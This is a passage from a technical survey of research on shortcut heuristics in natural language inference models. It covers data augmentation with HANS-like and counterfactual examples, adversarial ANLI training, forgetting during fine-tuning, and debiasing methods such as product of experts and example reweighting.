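| Clause after a verb | "The president remembered that the actors performed" / "The actors performed" | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker" | 43% | 98% |

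The result for adverbs is the most encouraging, because none of the added examples showed that "certainly" and "probably" have different effects. BERT must have learned the difference in pre-training or from MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other templates trained it not to treat every clause of the premise as entailed, so it could use what it had already learned about the adverbs. ESIM, which has much less pre-training, correctly labelled only 33% of the non-entailments with adverbs.

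On the "because" and "unless" templates, BERT had replaced one blanket rule with another and now answered "non-entailment" almost every time. Its average accuracy across the two was about 52%, no better than guessing.

Passive sentences show how this can happen. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT got every entailed passive right. When the added data contained only the non-entailed kind, it got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. When the added data contained only the entailed kind, it got every non-entailed passive wrong, as it had after training on MultiNLI alone.

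McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a dataset that Dasgupta and others published in 2018. Its sentences compare two things, for example saying that a cat is not nastier than a dog, and its non-entailed hypotheses swap the two. Adding the HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS contains no comparisons and has a different vocabulary, so the gain on short sentences can't come from memorised templates. The researchers suspect that long sentences benefited less because most HANS sentences are short.

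### Teaching one construction and testing the others

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT may lack the necessary knowledge of syntax, or it may have that knowledge but not apply it because MultiNLI rarely requires it. If BERT has the knowledge, a few training examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others. If it doesn't, it would have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples.

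One test used pairs made from MultiNLI itself. In the most successful version, a program used an existing hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the premise. It swapped the subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair a non-entailment. Some of these labels are doubtful, since "The buyer met the seller" probably does entail "The seller met the buyer".

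The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each set. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. On the HANS non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words, accuracy rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% respectively. (The first and last figures match those for short comparisons only by coincidence.)

This average includes subject-object swaps, the construction used in the added pairs. On the other constructions, average accuracy rose from 30% to 66% with the largest set of added pairs. The next table shows the results for that set by construction.

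| HANS examples | Non-entailments, before | Non-entailments, after | Entailments, before | Entailments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% | – | – |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passives | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |
| All subsequence examples | 5% | 23% | 99% | 85% |
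| All constituent examples | 13% | 18% | 99% | 97% |

For prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, accuracy rose much more on non-entailments than it fell on entailments, so BERT had become better at telling the two apart. For passives, the average of the two accuracies fell from about 50% to 40%. The averages for the subsequence and constituent examples barely changed. The only large improvement within the subsequence group was on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%.

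Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had much of the syntax it needed. Even 405 pairs, about 0.1% of MultiNLI's training data, produced most of the gain. That would hardly be enough to teach relative clauses from scratch, especially since the pairs were meant to teach only the swap. The researchers suspect, however, that BERT's pre-training did not give it an adequate representation of passives.

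BERT may have learned to reject hypotheses that reverse the order of the nouns, a simpler rule that could also explain the failure on passives. Every added pair swaps the subject and object and is labeled "non-entailment", which fits this rule. The rule gives the wrong answer for both kinds of passive, because the entailed hypothesis reverses the nouns and the non-entailed one doesn't. It would also explain the gain on prepositional phrases, but not the gains on relative clauses and conjunctions, where the non-entailed hypotheses keep the nouns in order. The argument that BERT already knew the syntax therefore depends mainly on the gains on those two constructions.

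Giving all the added pairs the same label may have caused some of the losses on entailments. In another version, the researchers combined swaps with pairs that used passive sentences, some of which were entailments. With 405 added pairs from this mixture, accuracy was 64% on the non-entailments that rearrange words and 92% on the corresponding entailments. With swaps alone, it was 71% and 77%, a lower average.

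### How many counterexamples are enough?

*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) studied this question with an artificial task, which allowed exact control over which shortcuts worked. A small network had to label sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. A "strong" feature always determined the label, and a "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, usually occurred with the strong one. In the easiest version, the strong feature was the presence of the number 1. The table shows the four kinds of sequence and roughly what they correspond to in NLI.

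| Features present | Label | Counterpart in NLI if lexical overlap is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 1 | An entailment that repeats the premise's words |
| Weak only | 0 | "The lawyer saw the actor" / "The actor saw the lawyer" |
| Strong only | 1 | An entailment in different words |
| Neither | 0 | A non-entailment in different words |

The initial training data had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so the shortcut was always right. The researchers then added between 0 and 100,000 sequences of each of the two kinds that have only one feature. They trained nearly 1,200 networks.

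Adding weak-only sequences made the networks better at those sequences but, on average, had no clear effect on strong-only ones. In NLI, examples like the one about the lawyer and the actor may teach a model to reject similar pairs without helping it recognise entailments that are worded differently.

Small additions often led a network to learn another bad rule. When up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences were added (1% of the initial data), accuracy on such sequences rose while accuracy on those with neither feature stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to shift from predicting 0 whenever a sequence had no 2 to predicting 1. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence together only with larger additions.

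The number of weak-only sequences needed also depended on how hard the strong feature was to detect. When the strong feature was the presence of the number 1, networks learned it with only one weak-only sequence for every 10,000 that had both features. When it was a repeated number anywhere in the sequence, equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence were often not enough. In those cases, networks stopped using the weak feature but did not reliably use the strong one.

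By this standard, the 405 pairs that Min and colleagues added should have been far too few. The difference may be pre-training, which the small networks lacked. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes later research by Lovering and others on pre-trained models. They found that a feature's influence depends on how easily a model can extract it after pre-training and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. If BERT can already identify subjects and objects easily, a few hundred examples may be enough to make it use them. There may be no single number of counterexamples that works for every model, because the number needed depends on what the model already represents.

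### Rewriting pairs by hand

HANS-like examples target one already identified shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried a method that doesn't require a list of shortcuts. They asked crowd workers to change the labels of SNLI pairs by editing the text no more than necessary. For example, one premise described a woman cutting something with scissors, which entailed the hypothesis that she was using a tool. A worker edited the premise so that she was reading about scissors, which was meant to contradict the hypothesis.

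Workers edited the premise of each pair twice, once for each of the other two labels, and separately did the same with the hypothesis. This gave four new versions of each original, or 6,664 edited training pairs. Three of the five versions have the same hypothesis but different labels, so clues in that hypothesis can't determine the label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 44.0% on SNLI when its training data included the edited pairs, compared with 60.2% when it was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

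The table shows the accuracy of BERT when it had access to both sentences.

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on the edited pairs helped most on edited premises, where it worked better than training on 60 times as much ordinary data. But the edited test pairs came from the same project as the edited training pairs. Kaushik and colleagues tested their sentiment classifiers on reviews and posts from other sources, usually with good results, but they did no such test for NLI.

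Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, training on the original and edited pairs together gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The results were similar on most challenge sets.

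The model trained on edited pairs did worse than the other two on the negation stress test. Every model scored below 3% on HANS, presumably counting only its non-entailment examples, since always answering "entailment" gives 50% on the full set. Removing clues from the hypothesis thus did not remove the overlap shortcut. The edited pairs were also less varied, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers see no clear reason to pay for edits as training data if editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one.

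### Why edits of one kind may not help with another

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a premise says that two children are eating a pizza, and a worker contradicts it by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. "Two" and every other word the worker left alone now occur once with each label. A model trained on many such edits learns to ignore these words, and may then fail when another hypothesis says "three" where its premise says "two".

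The same point follows from a simple calculation. Code the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1, and let a valid feature have the average value yμ in the original examples. An edit reverses the label to −y. If the edit leaves this feature alone, its average over both versions, multiplied by the label, is:

½(yμ × y) + ½(yμ × −y) = ½μ − ½μ = 0

The feature now appears unrelated to the label. This is desirable for a spurious feature, but by the same calculation, a valid feature that the workers happened not to edit also appears unrelated. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He show that editing only some of the valid features can be worse than editing none. This happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the valid signal, measured as the squared length of their average vector.

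They found the same pattern in real data after sorting the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. Each set contained either ordinary SNLI pairs or original pairs together with edits of one type. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
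| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by 4 points but reduced it by 14 on changes to negation. Training on phrase replacements carried over better, probably because they include many kinds of change. Including more types of edit in the same amount of training data also raised accuracy on MultiNLI. Joshi and He also found that the crowd workers' edits had strengthened the associations of word overlap and negation with particular labels, which may explain the poor results on the negation stress test.

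### Edits by language models

LLMs can produce such edits more cheaply. Román Jaimes had GPT-5 mini edit SNLI premises whose hypotheses contained strong clue phrases, and kept an edit only if two LLM judges accepted it. Fine-tuning ELECTRA-Small on 14,631 original pairs and their edited versions raised its accuracy on a contrast set from 81.6% to 90.4%. The model labelled both versions correctly for 81.0% of the originals, up from 63.5%.

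The contrast set contains 468 pairs from SNLI's validation data and 468 edited versions. The training and test edits came from the same procedure, which selected pairs using its ranking of clue phrases. The only other test used ordinary SNLI pairs. The study therefore shows a gain on held-out examples of the same kind, as inoculation does, but does not test whether the gain carries over to another dataset.

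After fine-tuning, the model mislabelled about 90 of the 936 examples. These errors fell in about 89 of the 468 pairs of original and edited examples, so almost every one of those pairs had one correct answer and one wrong one. This could happen if the model sometimes gave both versions the same answer despite the edit to the premise.

### Training on successive rounds of ANLI

The hypotheses in ANLI are more varied, because crowd workers could use any strategy that made a model fail. Nie and colleagues trained versions of BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, alone and with one, two or three rounds of ANLI added. The table shows each version's accuracy on each round's test set and on the MultiNLI development pairs from familiar text sources.

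| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| With round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| With rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

The 0.0% results from the design, because workers in round 1 wrote examples to fool a BERT model trained on this data. Later rounds used different models.

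Gains came mainly from training on the round being tested. Before BERT trained on round 3, its accuracy on that round was at best 33.4%, about what guessing would give. Training on round 2 raised its accuracy on round 1 by 13 points, but both rounds use passages from Wikipedia.

Most of the gain carried over to new annotators. Nie and colleagues reserved the pairs written by some workers for the test sets. After training on all three rounds, BERT's accuracy rose from 19.9% to 46.3% on these pairs and from 19.8% to 50.5% on the test sets as a whole.

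Some of the improvement may come from clues in ANLI's own hypotheses. After training on all the data, including an added fact-checking dataset, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on round 1, compared with 49.7% for the hypothesis-only version. Seeing the premise made little difference on round 2 (48.9% against 46.3%) or round 3 (44.4% against 42.8%). The test sets for those two rounds contain pairs that had already fooled RoBERTa models, so this comparison may understate what the model learned from ANLI.

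Tests outside ANLI provide better evidence. The next table shows how RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI score on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, and on the hard SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Where a stress test has two versions, the table gives the score for the one whose text sources also appear in MultiNLI's training data.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
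|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Length mismatch | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Hard SNLI pairs | 84.5% | 84.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that ANLI seems particularly useful for the tests on negation, word overlap, numbers and antonyms, but their figures support this only for numbers and antonyms. The gain on antonyms is weak evidence, because a model can improve on that test just by answering "contradiction" more often.

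The 18.5-point gain on numbers is more impressive. Many ANLI pairs involve numbers or dates, but crowd workers wrote them about real passages, so RoBERTa could not have learned the stress test's templates from them. It may still have learned a narrower skill than comparing numbers, since a few rules about phrases such as "more than" solve most of the test.

A gain on an outside dataset does not prove that a model has stopped using shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work on both datasets. *Think Twice* (2023) measured how strongly question answering models relied on particular spurious features, and found that models trained directly on outside datasets still relied on these features more than people did.

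## What does further training cost elsewhere, and do other training methods avoid the cost?

Inoculation can lower a model's accuracy on its original task. The original test set measures that loss but not any loss on other kinds of NLI data, where accuracy may fall even as the original score rises.

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD [out-of-distribution] Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, looked for losses of this kind in LLMs that customers can fine-tune only through the developer's service. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested it on SNLI and eleven other test sets. They counted six of the eleven as hard because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them: the three ANLI rounds, WANLI, a test of what speakers imply without saying, and COPA-NLI, which asks which of two causes or effects is more likely. The five easier sets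 included two from MultiNLI.

| Model | SNLI | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

About two thirds of Gemini's drop in accuracy on the hard sets came from two of those sets. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 58.8% on implied meanings and from 92.3% to 75.8% on causes and effects. The drop on implied meanings may reflect SNLI's strict guidelines for entailment, which could teach a model to label anything merely implied as neutral.

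Both models improved by 2 to 6 points on MultiNLI. Anyone who tested them only on that dataset would have concluded that fine-tuning on SNLI helps with unfamiliar data, although some of the gain may come from habits shared by the crowd workers who wrote the two datasets.

Some of the loss may come from skipping step-by-step reasoning. The original models were given three solved examples and reasoned before answering, whereas the fine-tuned models answered directly. GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets stayed between 59.6% and 59.7% whether it was trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 pairs. This is consistent with a loss caused by the change of format, but also with fine-tuning having done all its damage by 5,000 pairs. Testing the original models without reasoning would help to separate these explanations.

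Even after these losses, the LLMs did much better than encoders. DeBERTa-large, an encoder trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, scored 93.1% on SNLI but only 48.4% on the hard sets.

### Choosing better examples

Customers of a closed model can't change how it trains, but they can choose the data. Stacey and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 15% of them. They tried several kinds of replacement:

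- **Uncertain pairs.** They chose new SNLI pairs for which the fine-tuned model's probabilities had the highest entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is 1.10 when all three labels are equally likely and 0.11 when their probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%.
- **Misclassified pairs.** They chose new SNLI pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong.
- **Pairs rated difficult.** The model scored each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10 before fine-tuning.
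- **Joined hypotheses.** They combined three hypotheses about the same premise. The result is a contradiction if any part is, otherwise neutral if any part is, and otherwise an entailment.
- **Synthetic pairs.** The LLM wrote new pairs on various subjects. The short version had one-sentence premises. The complex version had four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on several parts of them.

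The table shows the change in GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points. The last column comes from a manual check of 50 examples of each kind.

| Replacement | Hard sets | Easier sets | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SNLI pairs | −0.11 | −0.47 | – |
| Uncertain pairs | +1.45 | +0.65 | 24% |
| Misclassified pairs | −0.23 | −1.01 | 54% |
| Pairs rated difficult | +0.84 | +0.29 | 16% |
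| Joined hypotheses | +1.15 | −0.70 | – |
| Short synthetic pairs | −0.81 | +3.66 | 4% |
| Complex synthetic pairs | +1.25 | +2.61 | 12% |

Misclassified pairs were the most difficult, but the checker considered more than half of their labels wrong, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI training pairs. When a good model disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong. Uncertain pairs were nearly as difficult and had fewer than half as many errors. These error rates reflect one person's judgement.

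Wrong labels were also a problem in the complex synthetic data. Stacey and colleagues had the LLM label each pair eight times and kept only the pairs for which all eight labels agreed. Without this filter, training on the complex pairs gave 58.6% on the hard sets, worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

None of the replacements restored GPT-4o-mini's original 64.8% on the hard sets, and the best reached 61.1%. Complex synthetic pairs raised Gemini's average by 2.8 points to 68.7%, still 8 points below its level before fine-tuning. They lowered Command R's average by 1.2 points, although that model trained on pairs written by GPT-4o-mini rather than on pairs it wrote itself.

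### Why the hard and easier sets respond differently

Stacey and colleagues attribute the gains on the hard sets to difficult examples, which SNLI has too few of. The short synthetic pairs were slightly easier than SNLI's but covered more subjects, so they helped mainly on tests that require simple inferences about unfamiliar material. A second experiment supports this explanation, because when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI, which already covers several kinds of text, adding short synthetic pairs no longer improved the average on the easier sets.

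The averages also depend heavily on individual datasets. With 20 training runs instead of 5, the gain from uncertain pairs on the hard sets shrank to 0.94 points, though it became statistically significant. COPA-NLI, one of the six hard sets, rose by 4.4 points in those runs, which accounts for 0.74 of the 0.94. The gain from joined hypotheses also came almost entirely from COPA-NLI. These two results therefore don't show that difficult examples help on difficult tests in general. The gain from complex synthetic pairs is better evidence for that, because it came from all three rounds of ANLI.

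A single dataset is also the reason short synthetic pairs seemed to lower accuracy on the hard sets. Accuracy on the implied-meanings dataset fell by 9.4 points, while accuracy on WANLI and the first round of ANLI rose by about 3 points each.

### Does synthetic data strengthen the overlap shortcut?

Hypotheses written by LLMs can contain stronger clues to the label than those written by crowd workers, so training on them might make a model rely more on shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy to classify MultiNLI pairs and another to write new pairs, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs. They expected the classifier's MultiNLI score to rise and its HANS score to fall.

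This clearly happened for only one of six starting points, a classifier trained on 20,000 MultiNLI pairs. In most settings, however, further training on real MultiNLI pairs raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than further training on synthetic pairs did.

A likely explanation is that pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis were more than twice as common in the synthetic data as in MultiNLI, but hardly more reliable as a sign of entailment. They made up 3.9% of the synthetic entailments and 1.6% of those in MultiNLI. They also became more common among the other labels, so if the three labels are equally frequent, such a pair is an entailment 91% of the time in the synthetic data and 90% of the time in MultiNLI.

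As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on these lowered accuracy on the matching HANS non-entailments towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore worsen the weakness if it is biased enough, but this generator's unfiltered output was not biased enough to do so. The generator, Llama 2 7B, is old and fairly small, and other models may generate data with different biases.

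### Why models forget

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model also uses for other tasks, but the fine-tuning loss doesn't measure errors on those tasks. Training can therefore improve performance on the new examples while ruining it on other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that Thorne and Vlachos used to protect ESIM's MultiNLI accuracy. It adds a term to the fine-tuning loss L_FT:

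L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, θᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the original task are to that weight. Thorne and Vlachos estimated it by squaring the derivative of the label's log probability with respect to the weight, then averaging over a sample of original examples.

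The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value. The pull is strong for weights that matter to the original task and weak for the rest, so the model can learn the new examples mainly by changing the less important weights.

Thorne and Vlachos tested the method on FEVER, a fact-checking task in which the labels of some claims can be predicted without the evidence. They fine-tuned on about 700 balanced examples, in which each claim is true according to one passage and false according to another.

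| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, balanced | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER and balanced examples mixed | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then balanced examples | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, with equal springs | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

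Elastic weight consolidation recovered 3.4 of the 8.1 points that BERT had lost on FEVER, but lowered accuracy on the balanced examples by 2 points. It preserved more of the original accuracy than penalizing changes to all weights equally, so estimating each weight's importance helped.

Mixing the balanced examples into the original training data caused no forgetting on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos call the gains modest, which is fair for BERT, but RoBERTa gained more than two thirds as much as it did from fine-tuning. Someone who still has the original data may not need a second stage of training.

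Neither remedy transfers easily to the LLMs that Stacey and colleagues studied. Customers can't add a penalty to a closed model's loss. It's also unclear which data should determine how strongly to penalize changes to each weight, because the abilities at risk come from pre-training rather than from one earlier dataset.

### Debiasing without challenge examples

Debiasing methods use only the original training data but make a known clue less useful during training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a method called product of experts. They first trained a simple model that could use only the suspected clue. They then froze it and trained the main model in combination with it:

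p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The main model outputs the probabilities p, and the biased model outputs the probabilities b. This formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1. Training minimises the error of the combination p̂ but updates only the main model's weights. At test time, the prediction comes from p alone.

Suppose the premise is that everyone in the room is dancing and the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping". The correct label is entailment, but the word "nobody" makes the biased model strongly favour contradiction.

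| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, p | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Combination, p̂ | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The main model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.60, but the combination gives it only 0.14. The training signal that raises the correct label's score is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.86 here, compared with 0.40 if the main model trained alone. To correct the combination, the main model has to learn to use the premise to identify the entailment.

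Now suppose the premise describes a sleeping man, so contradiction is the correct label, and the main model gives it a probability of 0.60. The combination gives it 0.96, so the signal falls from 0.40 to 0.04. Because the biased model already gives contradiction a high probability, this pair does little to teach the main model that "nobody" suggests contradiction.

The formula has a justification in probability theory. Let x_b be the part of a pair that contains the clue and x_r the rest. If the two are independent once the label y is known, Bayes' rule gives:

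p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) × p(y | x_b) / p(y)

When the labels are equally common, p(y) makes no difference. The biased model supplies p(y | x_b), so the main model learns p(y | x_r), the prediction based on everything except the clue.

The independence assumption often fails. Clark and colleagues added two tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses. The first usually revealed the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, instead of the correct 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the biased model's expected mistakes, and kept doing so after the biased model was removed.

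They therefore tried a variant that multiplies log b by a number the main model computes for each example. This solved the problem with the two tokens, but on some tasks the model set the number close to zero and learned the clue anyway. A further variant adds a penalty that discourages values close to zero.

### Weighting the examples instead

A simpler approach reduces the weight of examples that the biased model gets right. Clark and colleagues used a weight of 1 − b_y, where b_y is the biased model's probability for the correct label. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used 1 / P(y | h), where h is the hypothesis. If a certain hypothesis has the label contradiction in 90 cases and each of the other labels in 5, the total weights are:

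- contradiction: 90 × 1/0.90 = 100
- entailment: 5 × 1/0.05 = 100
- neutral: 5 × 1/0.05 = 100

The hypothesis no longer predicts the label. But the few exceptions receive very large weights, so a small error in estimating P(y | h) can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the weights to limit this effect.

With the best smoothing value tried, the accuracy of a DIIN model trained on MultiNLI rose from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI and from 56.7% to 58.4% on SICK, but fell from 76.2% to 71.5% on MultiNLI itself. Some of that fall comes from losing clues that work on MultiNLI.

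### Results on HANS

For HANS, Clark and colleagues gave their biased model five features that describe how closely the hypothesis matches the premise, such as whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Training on MultiNLI | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Weighted examples | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
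| Variable influence of the biased model | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| The same, with the added penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Debiasing lowered MultiNLI scores by about a point at most, far less than GPT-4o-mini and Gemini lost on the hard sets. Simple weighting worked best, but the gains on HANS were much smaller than those from training on HANS examples.

These gains are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, noted that published HANS scores for the smaller BERT without debiasing ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own training program produced an average of 69% over 16 runs, about as high as the best debiased model in the table, and the larger RoBERTa reached 82%. They also tried removing the clue from BERT's final representation after training, but the resulting model scored 50.6% on HANS, about chance, and only 56.3% on MultiNLI.

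Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, made a fairer comparison by training all their models with the same program, five times each. Debiasing helped on HANS, but how much varied greatly between methods. Ordinary BERT correctly labelled 38.9% of the non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points between runs, while debiased models averaged between 53% and 75%. On the subsequence non-entailments, debiasing raised accuracy from 6.5% to between 13% and 58%.

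Product of experts did not reliably help on other datasets. When Stacey and colleagues compared earlier work, a BERT model trained on SNLI with this method in 2020 scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on MultiNLI than ordinary BERT.

### A recent test on SNLI

In April 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reported debiasing ELECTRA-Small with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

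The study weighted each example by 1 / c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in whichever label it prefers. Despite its title, it did not multiply predictions. Unlike the earlier weights, these don't depend on whether the preferred label is correct. If "nobody" makes the hypothesis-only model confident of a contradiction, an entailment with "nobody" gets the same low weight as a typical contradiction, even though it could help the main model learn to ignore the clue.

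The agreement figures are also difficult to interpret, because even a model that made no errors would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. The study reports the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure can't apply to the same test pairs as the agreement figures, because two models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right on at least 46.8% of pairs, which is more than the reported agreement of 45.0%. If the lower figure is correct, the drop in agreement is plausible, but the hypothesis-only model was much weaker than other classifiers of its kind and probably missed many clues. The study didn't test on HANS, so its result is little evidence of whether the model would do better where the clues fail.

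### Settings chosen on the test set

Debiasing methods usually have a setting that controls their strength. Ordinary validation data can't show which value is best, since the spurious clue works there too. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of their added penalty using the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. On Adversarial SQuAD, the variant with this penalty gained 9 points, compared with 5 for the plain product of experts, which needed no such tuning, so some of the difference may come from fitting the test set.

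These methods need no challenge examples, but whoever chooses the clue also has to know what the challenge set tests. For HANS, the biased model's features include two of the heuristics that HANS was built around. For Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues got higher scores with a biased model that took into account that the distractor sentences never repeat numbers or pronouns from the question.

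### Reliance on other clues

A model that stops using one clue may switch to another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this by planting two independent clues in each of six artificial datasets. They debiased BERT against the first clue, treating the second as unknown, and measured how often its answers matched each clue. With two equally common labels, a model that ignores a clue matches it 50% of the time. The table shows results for four of the datasets, before and after training with product of experts.

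| Task | Matches the targeted clue | Matches the hidden clue | Accuracy without clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is larger | 99% → 50% | 53% → 60% | 95% → 94% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
| "And" and "or" | 85% → 50% | 64% → 75% | 100% → 94% |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 92% → 48% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |

Debiasing removed the targeted clue's influence every time, but reliance on the hidden clue rose in all six tasks. Accuracy on examples without clues barely improved and sometimes fell. A challenge set for the targeted clue would still have shown a large gain.

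The shift was greatest when the model had not learned the task well. On the pronoun task it did no better than chance when neither clue was present, so once debiasing took away one clue, the other was the only thing left to learn. Weighting the examples produced the same shift. A third method, confidence regularisation, trains the model to be less certain on examples that are easy for the biased model. It increased reliance on the hidden clue in only three of the six tasks, but it often left some reliance on the targeted one. The planted clues were unusually clean, so the shift may be smaller in real datasets, though nobody has the full list of clues needed to measure it completely there.

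### Clues that remain inside the model

Mendelson and Belinkov examined whether debiasing removes information about a clue from BERT's internal representation. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the vector that BERT uses for its answer whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They measured how easily the probe could do so by compression:

C = bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the vector / bits needed with it

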